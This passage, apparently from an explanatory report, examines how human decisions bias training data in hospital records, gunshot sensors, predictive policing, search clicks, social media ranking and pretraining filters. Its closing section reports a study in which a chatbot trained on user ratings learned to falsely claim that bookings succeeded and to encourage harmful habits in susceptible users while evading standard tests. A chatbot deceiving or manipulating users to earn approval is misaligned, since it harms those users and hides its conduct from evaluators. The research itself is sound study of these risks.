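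Other entries reflect decisions about timing and money. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. They also cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. A model trained on those records could learn that depression had become more common, even though the increase in diagnoses came from a change in payment rules.

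### What the time of a blood test reveals

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information about doctors laboratory records contain. They used 272 kinds of laboratory test to try to predict which of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 would be alive three years later. For each kind of test, they compared predictions from the result with predictions from the circumstances of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. Every model also included the patient's age, sex and race.

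For 233 of the 272 tests, having had the test was associated with the chance of survival, regardless of the result. The timing of the test predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction.

A white blood cell count outside the normal range can be a sign of infection or leukaemia, but patients with a normal count at 4 am were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Three years later, 85.4% of the 4 am patients were alive, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think somebody is seriously ill. They also seldom repeat a test within a day without a reason, and only 78.9% of patients whose normal count came within a day of another count survived. By contrast, patients who had a cholesterol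 test were more likely to survive, because doctors at these hospitals usually order one at a routine check-up.

The time on a test order is recorded automatically, but it is informative because a doctor looked at the patient and was worried. The doctor may never have written the worry down, so a model that uses the timestamp may also be using a human judgment that appears nowhere else in the record. Agniel and colleagues therefore object to treating these timing patterns as noise and recommend deliberately including them in models. For most of the tests they studied, the best predictions used both the timing and the result.

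Models that use the timing of blood tests can mislead people who forget that the timing reflects doctors' decisions. Suppose a hospital that used to test only very sick patients at 4 am starts drawing everyone's blood then for the morning round. A model trained on the old records would rate the whole ward as gravely ill. Or suppose two patients have the same infection, and the doctor tests one at once but makes the other wait until morning. The model would rate the second patient as healthier because the doctor took that patient less seriously. Agniel and colleagues note that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances of survival. A system that learned by trial and error from these records might recommend such delays if it treated the association between later tests and survival as causal.

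The study's models were deliberately simple, the records are old, and habits at other hospitals will differ. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally with the time of day. For white cell counts, whether the patient was staying in the hospital accounted for only part of the pattern.

The same habits affect who ends up in a training set. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Anaesthetists grade such patients' health before an operation. Patients graded four, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, who are graded one. To keep data quality high, researchers often exclude people with too few records, but here that would mostly exclude the healthy. The problem persists in newer work. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications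 in cancer* lists testing frequency and doctors' suspicions among the main biases in its data.

### Outcomes for people nobody tested

Records also leave out what would have happened if a doctor had decided differently. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this as one way a label can differ from what decision-makers care about. Researchers call it the *selective labels* problem when the outcome is known only for people someone chose to test or treat.

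In this invented example, 2,000 people come to an emergency department, and doctors decide whom to test for a blocked artery in the heart.

| Main complaint | Patients | True blockages | Patients tested | Blockages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 90 |
| Nausea and tiredness | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 12 |

The true risks are 10% with chest pain and 6% without it, but the hospital's records don't contain the table's column of true blockages. A developer who labels everyone without a positive test as healthy will get risks of 9% and 1.2%, so chest pain will seem to multiply the risk more than seven times. If she leaves out the untested patients instead, she will get 11.3% and 12%, and chest pain will seem to make almost no difference. Every test result is correct, and she would get the same wrong answers if she added records from ten more hospitals with the same testing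 habits.

She also can't assume that the doctors were wrong about the patients they didn't test. A doctor sees things that the model's data may lack, such as a patient's colour or a bedside heart tracing. If the model gives an untested patient a high risk, either the doctor missed something or the data left out something the doctor saw.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, told these apart for heart attacks. They trained a model to predict risk, picked out the cases where doctors' decisions departed from its predictions, and looked at what happened to the patients. Doctors tested many people whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit. To study untested patients, the researchers compared hospital shifts that test more people with shifts that test fewer. If patients arrive on one shift or another largely by chance, both groups should be about equally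 ill, so the comparison shows what more testing does for high-risk patients without the researchers having to guess why a doctor decided against a test.

The comparison was evidence that doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found suggestive evidence that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. An AI model trained to copy doctors' testing decisions would learn the same errors, even from an accurate log of test orders.

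Even with everyone's test results, developers would still have to decide what a model should predict. Obermeyer (2023), in slides titled *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, treats the definition of a heart attack as "a data question". Physically, a heart attack is damage to the heart caused by a blocked artery, but a model might instead predict the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or a particular pattern on a heart tracing. Each definition would include some patients as cases and exclude others.

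Treatment also changes the outcomes that later models learn from. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a care programme that improves patients' health while raising their medical costs. A model that uses cost as a measure of need would learn that patients in the programme had become sicker.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

A study of knee osteoarthritis suggests that a more objective measurement may not be the remedy for bias. Osteoarthritis wears down the joint, and radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, this had led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse.

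Jure Leskovec of Stanford and colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, tested another explanation, that the grade might miss damage that causes pain. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using each patient's own report of pain as the training signal instead of the radiologist's grade. They then checked how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for in 1,295 patients set aside from the start.

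The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in reported pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported pain 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among people with the same grade and 5.7 points among people with the same network score. The network had only the X-rays to work from, so much of the pain that the grades don't account for seems to come from the knee itself.

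Any score that reveals a patient's race will account for some of a racial gap, whether or not it measures damage, so a network that picked up on race could look better than it is. The network also reduced the unexplained gaps for patients with lower incomes and less education, which would be harder to recognise from a knee. This only partly answers the concern because the groups overlap. About six in ten Black patients had lower incomes, compared with a third of the others. More than half of the racial gap also remains unexplained, and stress could still account for some of it.

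The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of signal. Networks trained without Black patients did worse than networks trained on equally large groups that included them, and the same was true when patients with lower incomes or less education were left out. Asking patients about their pain would have helped less if the researchers had asked a narrower group.

In these two studies, spending understated Black patients' illness, and patients' complaints of pain exposed damage that the radiologist's grade had missed. Yet someone ranking these signals by how objective they sound would probably put spending first, the grade second and the complaint last. Only the patient feels pain, so a report of pain reflects the construct more directly than a grade based on an image does. Other self-reports can be less direct. Patients may have reasons to misstate how much they drink, and may not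 know how well their kidneys work. It is more useful to compare signals by how directly they reflect the construct than by whether they are human or automatic, which is a poor guide to directness.

The difference matters because doctors use severity grades when deciding who should get treatment such as a knee replacement. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could match them perfectly and still underrate patients whose pain the grades don't explain.

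### The need for a second measure

Each of these audits compared a signal with another measure of the same thing. Researchers can check pulse oximeters against arterial blood samples, but they have no equally good measure of health need. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in spending because they also had diagnoses and blood tests for the same people. With only billing records, they would have seen a well-calibrated program.

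The second measure can have the same faults as the first. A chronic condition is counted only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9, although they were sicker. Some of their illnesses are therefore probably missing from the records, and the true gap in health at equal scores may be larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions compared with 3.8. The result of a blood test depends less on a doctor's opinion, but someone still has to order the test.

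An audit based on illness also can't show whether the programme selects the patients who would benefit most. The hospital wanted to give those patients extra help and, like other health systems, assumed that they were the ones with the greatest needs. But someone with five advanced diseases might gain little from a dedicated nurse, while someone with poorly controlled diabetes might avoid years of complications. Neither spending nor a count of illnesses measures that benefit. To measure it, the hospital would have to offer places to some eligible patients by lottery and compare their health with that of the patients who missed out.

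## Where sensors are placed and what models learn from them

Hospital records include test results only for patients who were tested, and a city's street recordings cover only streets with microphones. This selection bias can grow if the city then uses a model based on these records to decide where to send police.

### From a loud bang to a police alert

About 170 US cities use ShotSpotter, the microphone network whose records suggested that residents of Washington, DC, report only about 12% of gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's audit, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), describes the steps between a loud bang and the arrival of police, and people make decisions at every step.

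| Step | What the equipment does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Nothing yet | City officials choose which districts to cover |
| Detection | Microphones pick up a bang, and software works out where it came from | Engineers choose which sounds trigger the system |
| Classification | Software flags sounds that resemble gunfire | Engineers choose how close the resemblance must be |
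| Review | The system plays the recording | A company employee decides whether it was gunfire |
| Dispatch | An app shows the alert to police | An analyst reports it, and emergency staff send officers |
| Outcome | Nothing | Officers decide how hard to search and what result to report |

A person listens to each sound before ShotSpotter issues an alert, so the alert isn't a strictly automatic record. The reviewers hear a bang but see nobody, so they have less opportunity for racial prejudice than an officer at the roadside. They can still confuse gunfire with fireworks.

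The microphones also miss some shots. Robert VerBruggen, in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025), a review for the Manhattan Institute think tank, writes that they can't reliably detect gunfire indoors, from guns with suppressors or from guns of .25 calibre or smaller. He cites an analysis by the newspaper South Side Weekly that found ShotSpotter missed about 20% of the outdoor shots within range of its Chicago sensors. The newspaper couldn't tell how many of the missed shots came from suppressed or small-calibre guns.

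### Which neighbourhoods get microphones

ShotSpotter costs $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year, so cities often cover only some neighbourhoods. In 2024 someone leaked the locations of more than 25,000 sensors to Wired magazine. Nearly 70% of the people living in census areas with at least one sensor were Black or Latino.

A city that ignored race and placed sensors where shootings happened would also produce a large racial gap in coverage, because Black Americans die in gun homicides at about 13 times the rate of white Americans. VerBruggen mapped shootings in Chicago, New York and Miami from 2014 to 2022 and found that the sensors were mostly where the shootings were. VerBruggen acknowledges that comparing maps by eye isn't a statistical test, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* supports the same conclusion for New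 York. It found that the first sensors went to Brooklyn and the Bronx, the boroughs with the most confirmed shootings, and generally to the precincts within them that had the most.

The evidence from Chicago is more mixed. In *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, the criminologist Eric Piza (2024) reports that the area with sensors had about twice the non-white population of the rest of the city, a poverty rate about 50% higher, and gun crime rates up to 1.5 times as high. Piza thinks these figures give some support to both sides.

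Shootings with victims are a fairly good basis for placing sensors, because few of them go unreported. In the first nine months of 2024, Chicago officers gave aid to gunshot victims after 160 sensor alerts, and in all but eight of those someone had also called 911. Gunfire that hits nobody is much less likely to prompt a call, so it mostly enters the records where there are microphones. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 outdoor gunfire incidents a year. Sensors in the first record 800 of them, and residents of the second, which has no sensors, report 120. A model trained on the combined records would rate the first district nearly seven times as dangerous.

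Removing sensors distorts comparisons over time in the same way. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024, after more than 33,000 alerts that year, only about a quarter of which had a matching 911 call. A model trained on gunfire records from before and after that date could learn that gunfire had fallen sharply, when the city had only stopped using the sensors. More interruptions like this are likely. Detroit's council renewed its contract by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Chicago is changing its plan for a new test of gunshot detection, CBS News reports in *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

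### Alerts without evidence

Chicago's auditors counted 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the figure to 10.9%. Officers most often recorded the outcome as "other police service" (29,480 alerts), a code that doesn't indicate whether anyone had fired a gun.

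Some of the remaining 90% may also have been gunfire. A revolver leaves no shell casings, a shooter can pick casings up, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the recording is evidence of gunfire. Citing a firm called Edgeworth Analytics, it says that only 0.5% of alerts across all its customers over four years were false. VerBruggen describes an analysis commissioned by SoundThinking that relied on errors reported by customers. Such a count will miss many false alarms, because officers who find nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

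Police in two other cities separated the alerts they had disproved from those they couldn't confirm. In New York in June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, ruled out 47 and could not do either for the other 771, so the share of false alarms could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, police found clear evidence of gunfire for 43% of alerts and disproved 1%, so between 1% and 57% could have been false alarms. Researchers have also test-fired guns near the sensors, and the share of shots the system identified ranged from 70% in St. Louis to over 99% in Charleston. These tests measure how often the system misses gunfire, but not how often a firework sets off an alert.

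How often officers find evidence also depends on how hard they look. In an Indianapolis trial of two companies' systems, the evidence rate was 8.2%, about a fifth of Winston-Salem's. VerBruggen cites research showing that officers in some short-staffed departments only glance around for victims and suspects, while others search on foot for casings, sometimes with dogs.

These outcomes would therefore make poor training labels. Suppose two districts each have 100 real shootings that trigger alerts. Officers reach the first district in five minutes and find casings 40 times, but take twenty minutes to reach the second and find casings 10 times. A developer who labels alerts "not gunfire" whenever officers find no evidence would train the software to rate alerts from the second district as less likely to be gunfire. This is the same selective labels problem as in the hospital records, with a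 search for casings in place of a blood test.

### What officers do with the alerts

Piza and colleagues compared areas with and without ShotSpotter, using over 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City. In Kansas City, alerts arrived on average 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident. In more than a quarter of cases, the alert and the call gave locations more than a block apart. GPS data from both cities showed that officers stopped their cars closer to the reported location after an alert than after a call, probably because callers often know only roughly where a sound came from.

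They also found that officers made stops and arrests at similar levels after alerts and after 911 calls. In most cases, this comparison was the same across racial groups. This is good evidence against the claim that an alert makes officers behave more aggressively than a call would. Alerts could still increase the total number of stops, because most have no matching call and so create extra police visits.

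The size of that increase is uncertain. In the Chicago audit, 1,056 alerts (2.1%) matched at least one report of a police stop, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases. If the same rate applied to the roughly 25,000 alerts without a 911 call in 2024, about 500 would have led to stops. The real number could be higher because the auditors found that officers often filed stops under the wrong event number.

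Officers also used the alerts as a general description of a neighbourhood. The auditors found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter without matching an alert, and read a sample of 72. In ten of these, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for a stop or search. In one case, a man swore at officers and gave them the middle finger. They noticed a heavy object in his pocket and patted him down, citing "many Shot Spotter alerts" and gang activity nearby, but found no weapon. In US courts, being in a high-crime area isn't enough to justify a stop, but officers may count it as one factor.

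Ten reports are too few to show how common this is. But an officer can cite frequent alerts only where the city has installed microphones, so where sensors are placed can affect who seems suspicious.

These encounters produce records of other crimes. In another case from the audit, officers responding to an alert about a single shot stopped a man walking out from beside a building. They found a small amount of crack cocaine and arrested him for possession. A man carrying the same drug in a district without microphones would have been less likely to meet the police that night. If the department forecasts drug crime from past arrests, this arrest becomes a reason to send officers back to the area.

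### How crime forecasts can confirm themselves

PredPol, a crime forecasting program later renamed Geolitica, treated crimes like earthquakes, each of which makes aftershocks more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its estimate of the crime rate in area *r* at time *t* as

λᵣ(*t*) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum covers past crimes recorded there at times *t*ᵢ. θ is the number of further crimes predicted to follow each one, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.5 and ω is 0.1 per day, a recorded crime adds 0.05 crimes a day to the forecast at first and about half that a week later. The formula doesn't use race, but it treats recorded crimes as if they were the only crimes, and whether an offence such as drug possession is recorded often depends on an officer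 being there.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) tested what PredPol's published method would do with drug crime records from Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. With these records, the method would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

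Lum and Isaac then simulated a year in which police found 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. The program predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. They conclude that the program was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug use was a useful test because health surveys provide a second measure of it. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Still, a study of drug crime shows less about burglary or robbery, which victims often report. Real forecasts raise similar concerns. For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the news organisation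 The Markup analysed Geolitica's predictions in 38 jurisdictions. The software disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents.

### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues use a simple model to show why such a loop occurs. In the model, a police chief has one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. The urn starts with 60 red balls for crimes recorded in district A and 40 black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each morning the chief draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour.

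Suppose the true crime rates are equal, and the officer has a 50% chance of finding a crime on any day in either district. Over 1,000 days, the officer will on average spend 600 days in A and find 300 crimes, and spend 400 days in B and find 200. The urn will then contain 360 red balls and 240 black ones, so it will still be 60% red. The chief will have 500 new, accurate records that seem to confirm that A has more crime.

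Luck in the early days can move the share of red balls up or down, but nothing pulls it towards 50%. The long-run share follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which averages 60% and falls between 50% and 69% about 95% of the time.

The result is worse if the true rates differ even slightly. When the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the model eventually sends the officer only to B. Each day in B is slightly more likely to turn up a crime, so black balls accumulate faster, which leads to more days in B.

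To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more records from the districts police visit more often. When the officer spends 60% of days in A, the chief ignores 60% of the crimes found there and 40% of those found in B. Of every 300 crimes found in A and 200 in B, 120 from each district go into the urn, and the share of red balls moves towards 50%. The chief could instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of patrol days, which gives 500 for both (300 ÷ 0.6 and 200 ÷ 0.4). In simulations with the Oakland data, the correction brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true ratio of crime, although they still varied a lot from day to day.

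The correction requires a department to know where its officers went. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they search every pedestrian in A and hardly anyone in B, dividing by patrol days leaves that difference in the data. No correction of this kind can recover crimes from a district that officers never visit.

### When sensors break the loop

Sensors can help because they keep recording when the officer is elsewhere. In this extension of the urn example, the two districts still have equal crime and the officer still starts by spending 60% of the time in A. A full day's patrol in either district now finds one crime, and a set of sensors records one other crime a day wherever the city installs it.

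| Sensors | New records per day in A | New records per day in B | A's share of new records | A's share of patrols in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% on average |
| In both districts | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% | 50% |
| Only in A | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 100% |

With sensors in both districts, the new records are more balanced than the old ones, so patrols gradually even out. With sensors only in A, perhaps because A had more recorded crime to begin with, the gap widens. Once A gets 80% of patrols, it produces 1.8 records a day to B's 0.2, or 90% of the total, and eventually the officer is always in A. This result is worse than having no sensors, even though the sensors in this example make no errors.

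A developer who knows where the sensors are can prevent this by comparing districts only on records that both can produce. The example also assumes that A and B have equal crime, but cities seem to have put gunshot sensors mostly in places that actually have more shootings.

Even coverage doesn't completely remove the feedback loop when crime rates differ. Suppose A has 60% of the crime, and the model gives equal weight to crimes that patrols find and crimes recorded independently by sensors or residents' reports. Ensign and colleagues' equation then gives A about 65% of patrols. The distortion shrinks as patrols supply less of the data. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that police learn of, and police at the scene report about 6%. If patrols supply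 6% of the records and independent reporting is even, A gets about 61% of patrols. The loop is therefore probably weak for burglary and much stronger for drug possession, which seldom has a victim to report it.

### Leaving out the crimes that officers discover

SoundThinking also sells ResourceRouter, a program that plans police patrols, and says it designed the program to avoid these loops. According to the company's *ResourceRouter Fact Sheet* (2023), the program uses data only on types of crime that the public typically reports, and excludes drug offences and traffic stops. In its *ResourceRouter FAQs*, the company says it also limits how long and how often officers patrol the same place.

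This approach removes crimes by category, so it doesn't remove every crime an officer discovers. The record of a robbery that an officer comes across on patrol can still enter the model. The company's documents are also inconsistent about vandalism. The fact sheet lists it as excluded, but the modelling policy (SoundThinking, 2023) makes it an exception to the exclusions.

The policy cites no independent test of whether these measures work. The Markup (2021) explained that outside tests of such products were rare because the companies hadn't publicly released their raw data. The Markup's analysis of Geolitica is the closest comparison, but its findings may not apply to a program that uses different data.

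Like 911 calls about gunfire, victims' reports are uneven. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crimes and then removed some according to how often victims in each district reported them. Two forecasting methods predicted too few hotspots where reporting was low. This bias can arise without feedback from patrols. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes flagging areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with similar areas, but notes that an unusual pattern doesn't reveal how much crime goes unreported.

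These programs should be compared with what police would otherwise do. Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when an algorithm chose 20 patrol areas with days when human analysts chose them. The trial's researchers found no significant difference between the two in arrests by race, but didn't study whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

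Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare forecasting programs with traditional hot spots policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. The forecasting programs were fairer and more accurate in the short term, but their bias grew faster. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, so, as with speeding stops, no single racial correction would suit every city.

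### Flu searches and phone records

Feedback can also distort records unrelated to policing. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches. As Lum and Isaac recount, it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic and then overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed the later errors on Google's own search suggestions, which had started offering flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. If 1,000 people with flu search for its symptoms and a suggestion leads 500 healthy people to do the same, a program that counts searches will overestimate flu by 50%.

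Phone location data can leave out people, just as uneven sensor coverage leaves out streets. Suppose a bus company plans its routes from phone records in two districts, each with 1,000 trips a day. The records capture 80% of trips in the district with younger residents and 40% in the one with older residents, so the company sees 800 trips and 400. It cuts services in the older residents' district, some of them stop travelling, and the next year's data show even fewer trips. A household travel survey that reached people without phones could reveal the mistake.

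## Models trained on what users click, upvote and rate

Companies train models on logs of what people do on search engines, social networks and chatbots. Each entry records a human act, such as clicking a link or tapping a thumbs-up, though nobody pays these users to judge anything. Those acts depend partly on the product's design. For example, Google's own suggestions led healthy people to search for flu.

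### Clicks and the order of search results

People click the first search result more often than the third, partly because it is usually better and partly because many of them never look at the third. Researchers call the effect of placement *position bias*. It is a form of selection bias, because a result that nobody looks at can't get a click, however relevant it is. If a search engine ranks results by clicks, the bias can reinforce itself, because results that start at the top get more clicks and so tend to stay there.

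*Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click) = *pₖ* × *z*

Here *pₖ* is the chance that someone looks at position *k*, and *z* is the chance that they click this result after looking. The log contains only clicks, so an engineer can't tell whether people rejected a result or never saw it.

Engineers can separate the effect of a result's position from that of its relevance by changing the order. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes an experiment in which a search engine randomly swaps the first result with a lower one. Suppose result A gets 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place, but only 10 when it is moved to third. A hasn't changed, so people must look at third place a third as often as first. Now suppose result B gets 15 clicks per 100 searches in third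 place. If everyone looks at first place, about 33 people in 100 look at third, so about 45% of those who see B click it, compared with 30% for A. B should therefore be on top.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) builds this correction into training by giving more weight to clicks on results that people were less likely to see, so each click on B would count three times. Shuffling results for the experiment puts worse ones at the top, which annoys users and can lose sales. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) therefore proposes learning the ranking and the position effect together from ordinary clicks. Without an experiment, the correction depends more on the model being right.

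Position bias is a hidden bias that engineers can measure, because they control the page that causes it. But correcting for it only recovers how often people click on what they see, so a misleading headline that tempts everyone who sees it will still score well.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want to see the posts they engage with. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for at least two minutes.

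In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the site's ranking would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read the posts yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

The posts Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political posts it selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each), and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall (by 0.06), but rated the ranked political posts lower than the latest political posts (by 0.18).

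Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was succeeding by the measure Twitter had chosen. This is proxy bias, because even a log that records every reply correctly includes replies to posts that annoyed people.

Using people's stated preferences instead brought a different problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so posts by what that person wanted to see, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because posts from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. If the aim is to find worthwhile posts, a reader's loyalty to one side is a source of observer bias. But the exercise may exaggerate the problem, because Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the posts, and civil posts from opponents may have been scarce.

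The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. The audit also covers only a short period. Over the years, Twitter's ranking affects whom people follow, so even a list of the latest posts partly reflects that ranking.

### Reddit votes and "quality" text

Before a chatbot learns from ratings, developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Much of the web is spam, code or repeated legal notices, so they have to choose what to keep. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its early model GPT-2, by collecting web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

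Those voters were picking links for other Reddit users. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of the data set, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were mostly British and American news organisations.

To choose text for GPT-3 automatically, OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and the pages found through Reddit from random web pages, then scored other pages by how closely they resembled the favoured sources.

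Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from its published description and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers, which they matched to data about each school and its area. Across 968 schools, average scores were higher where homes cost more, more adults had degrees and fewer people lived in the countryside. Each difference was small. Scores were one percentage point higher where homes cost twice as much, and also where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher.

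These differences add up. Suppose one public school is in a city where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another of the same size is in a county that is 70% rural, in an area where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The researchers' equation predicts a score about 10 points higher for the city school: 5 for being urban, 2 for education and 3 for home values. However, all the factors in the equation together explained only about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

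Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points.

Gururangan and colleagues found evidence that the classifier was not simply finding better writing. They found no difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English exam, the question the candidates had answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

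The study shows selection bias in whose writing gets into the training data, and proxy bias in using resemblance to a few sources as a measure of quality. It can't show how much of this bias came from Reddit votes, because Wikipedia and books also have narrow groups of authors.

Votes still influence newer filters. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to select training text, trained its classifier on 200,000 examples of good text. Some were answers from a synthetic data set for training assistants, and the rest were top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier as fast and effective.

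The classifier still scores quality in odd ways. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raise a page's score most include "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:", so a page can score higher by looking like a forum thread. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined extreme scores from a classifier trained on the same sources and found that it gave some clear, informative texts a 0% chance of being high quality and some nonsense a 100% chance. These are errors in the classifiers, whether or not the voters have good taste.

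Developers can also have an existing language model rate text against a written definition of quality, a method described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Outsiders can read and dispute a written definition, which they can't do with the taste of thousands of anonymous voters, but they would still need to check how the model applies it.

Recent audits still find uneven results. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language was often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove harmful text rather than poor writing. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs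 caught a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people.

Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they read. The figure may not hold for the web in general, because both were linguistics students and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. But Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, had also found that harm filters made vulnerable groups less visible in training data while removing harmful content.

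### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

Many chatbots let people rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what could go wrong if developers trained on these ratings. They had a small chatbot talk to users played by language models in four settings, including travel booking and therapy-style conversations. After each round, they trained the chatbot to give more answers like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down.

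In the travel setting, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give the chatbot a poor rating when it reported the failure, so it learned to tell them that it had made the booking. In the therapy setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to identify them from details in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, did not change.

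The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the travel setting, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead.

These ratings suffered from proxy bias, because a user can be satisfied even if the flight wasn't booked or the decision wasn't safe. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are. They also used small models and no real users.

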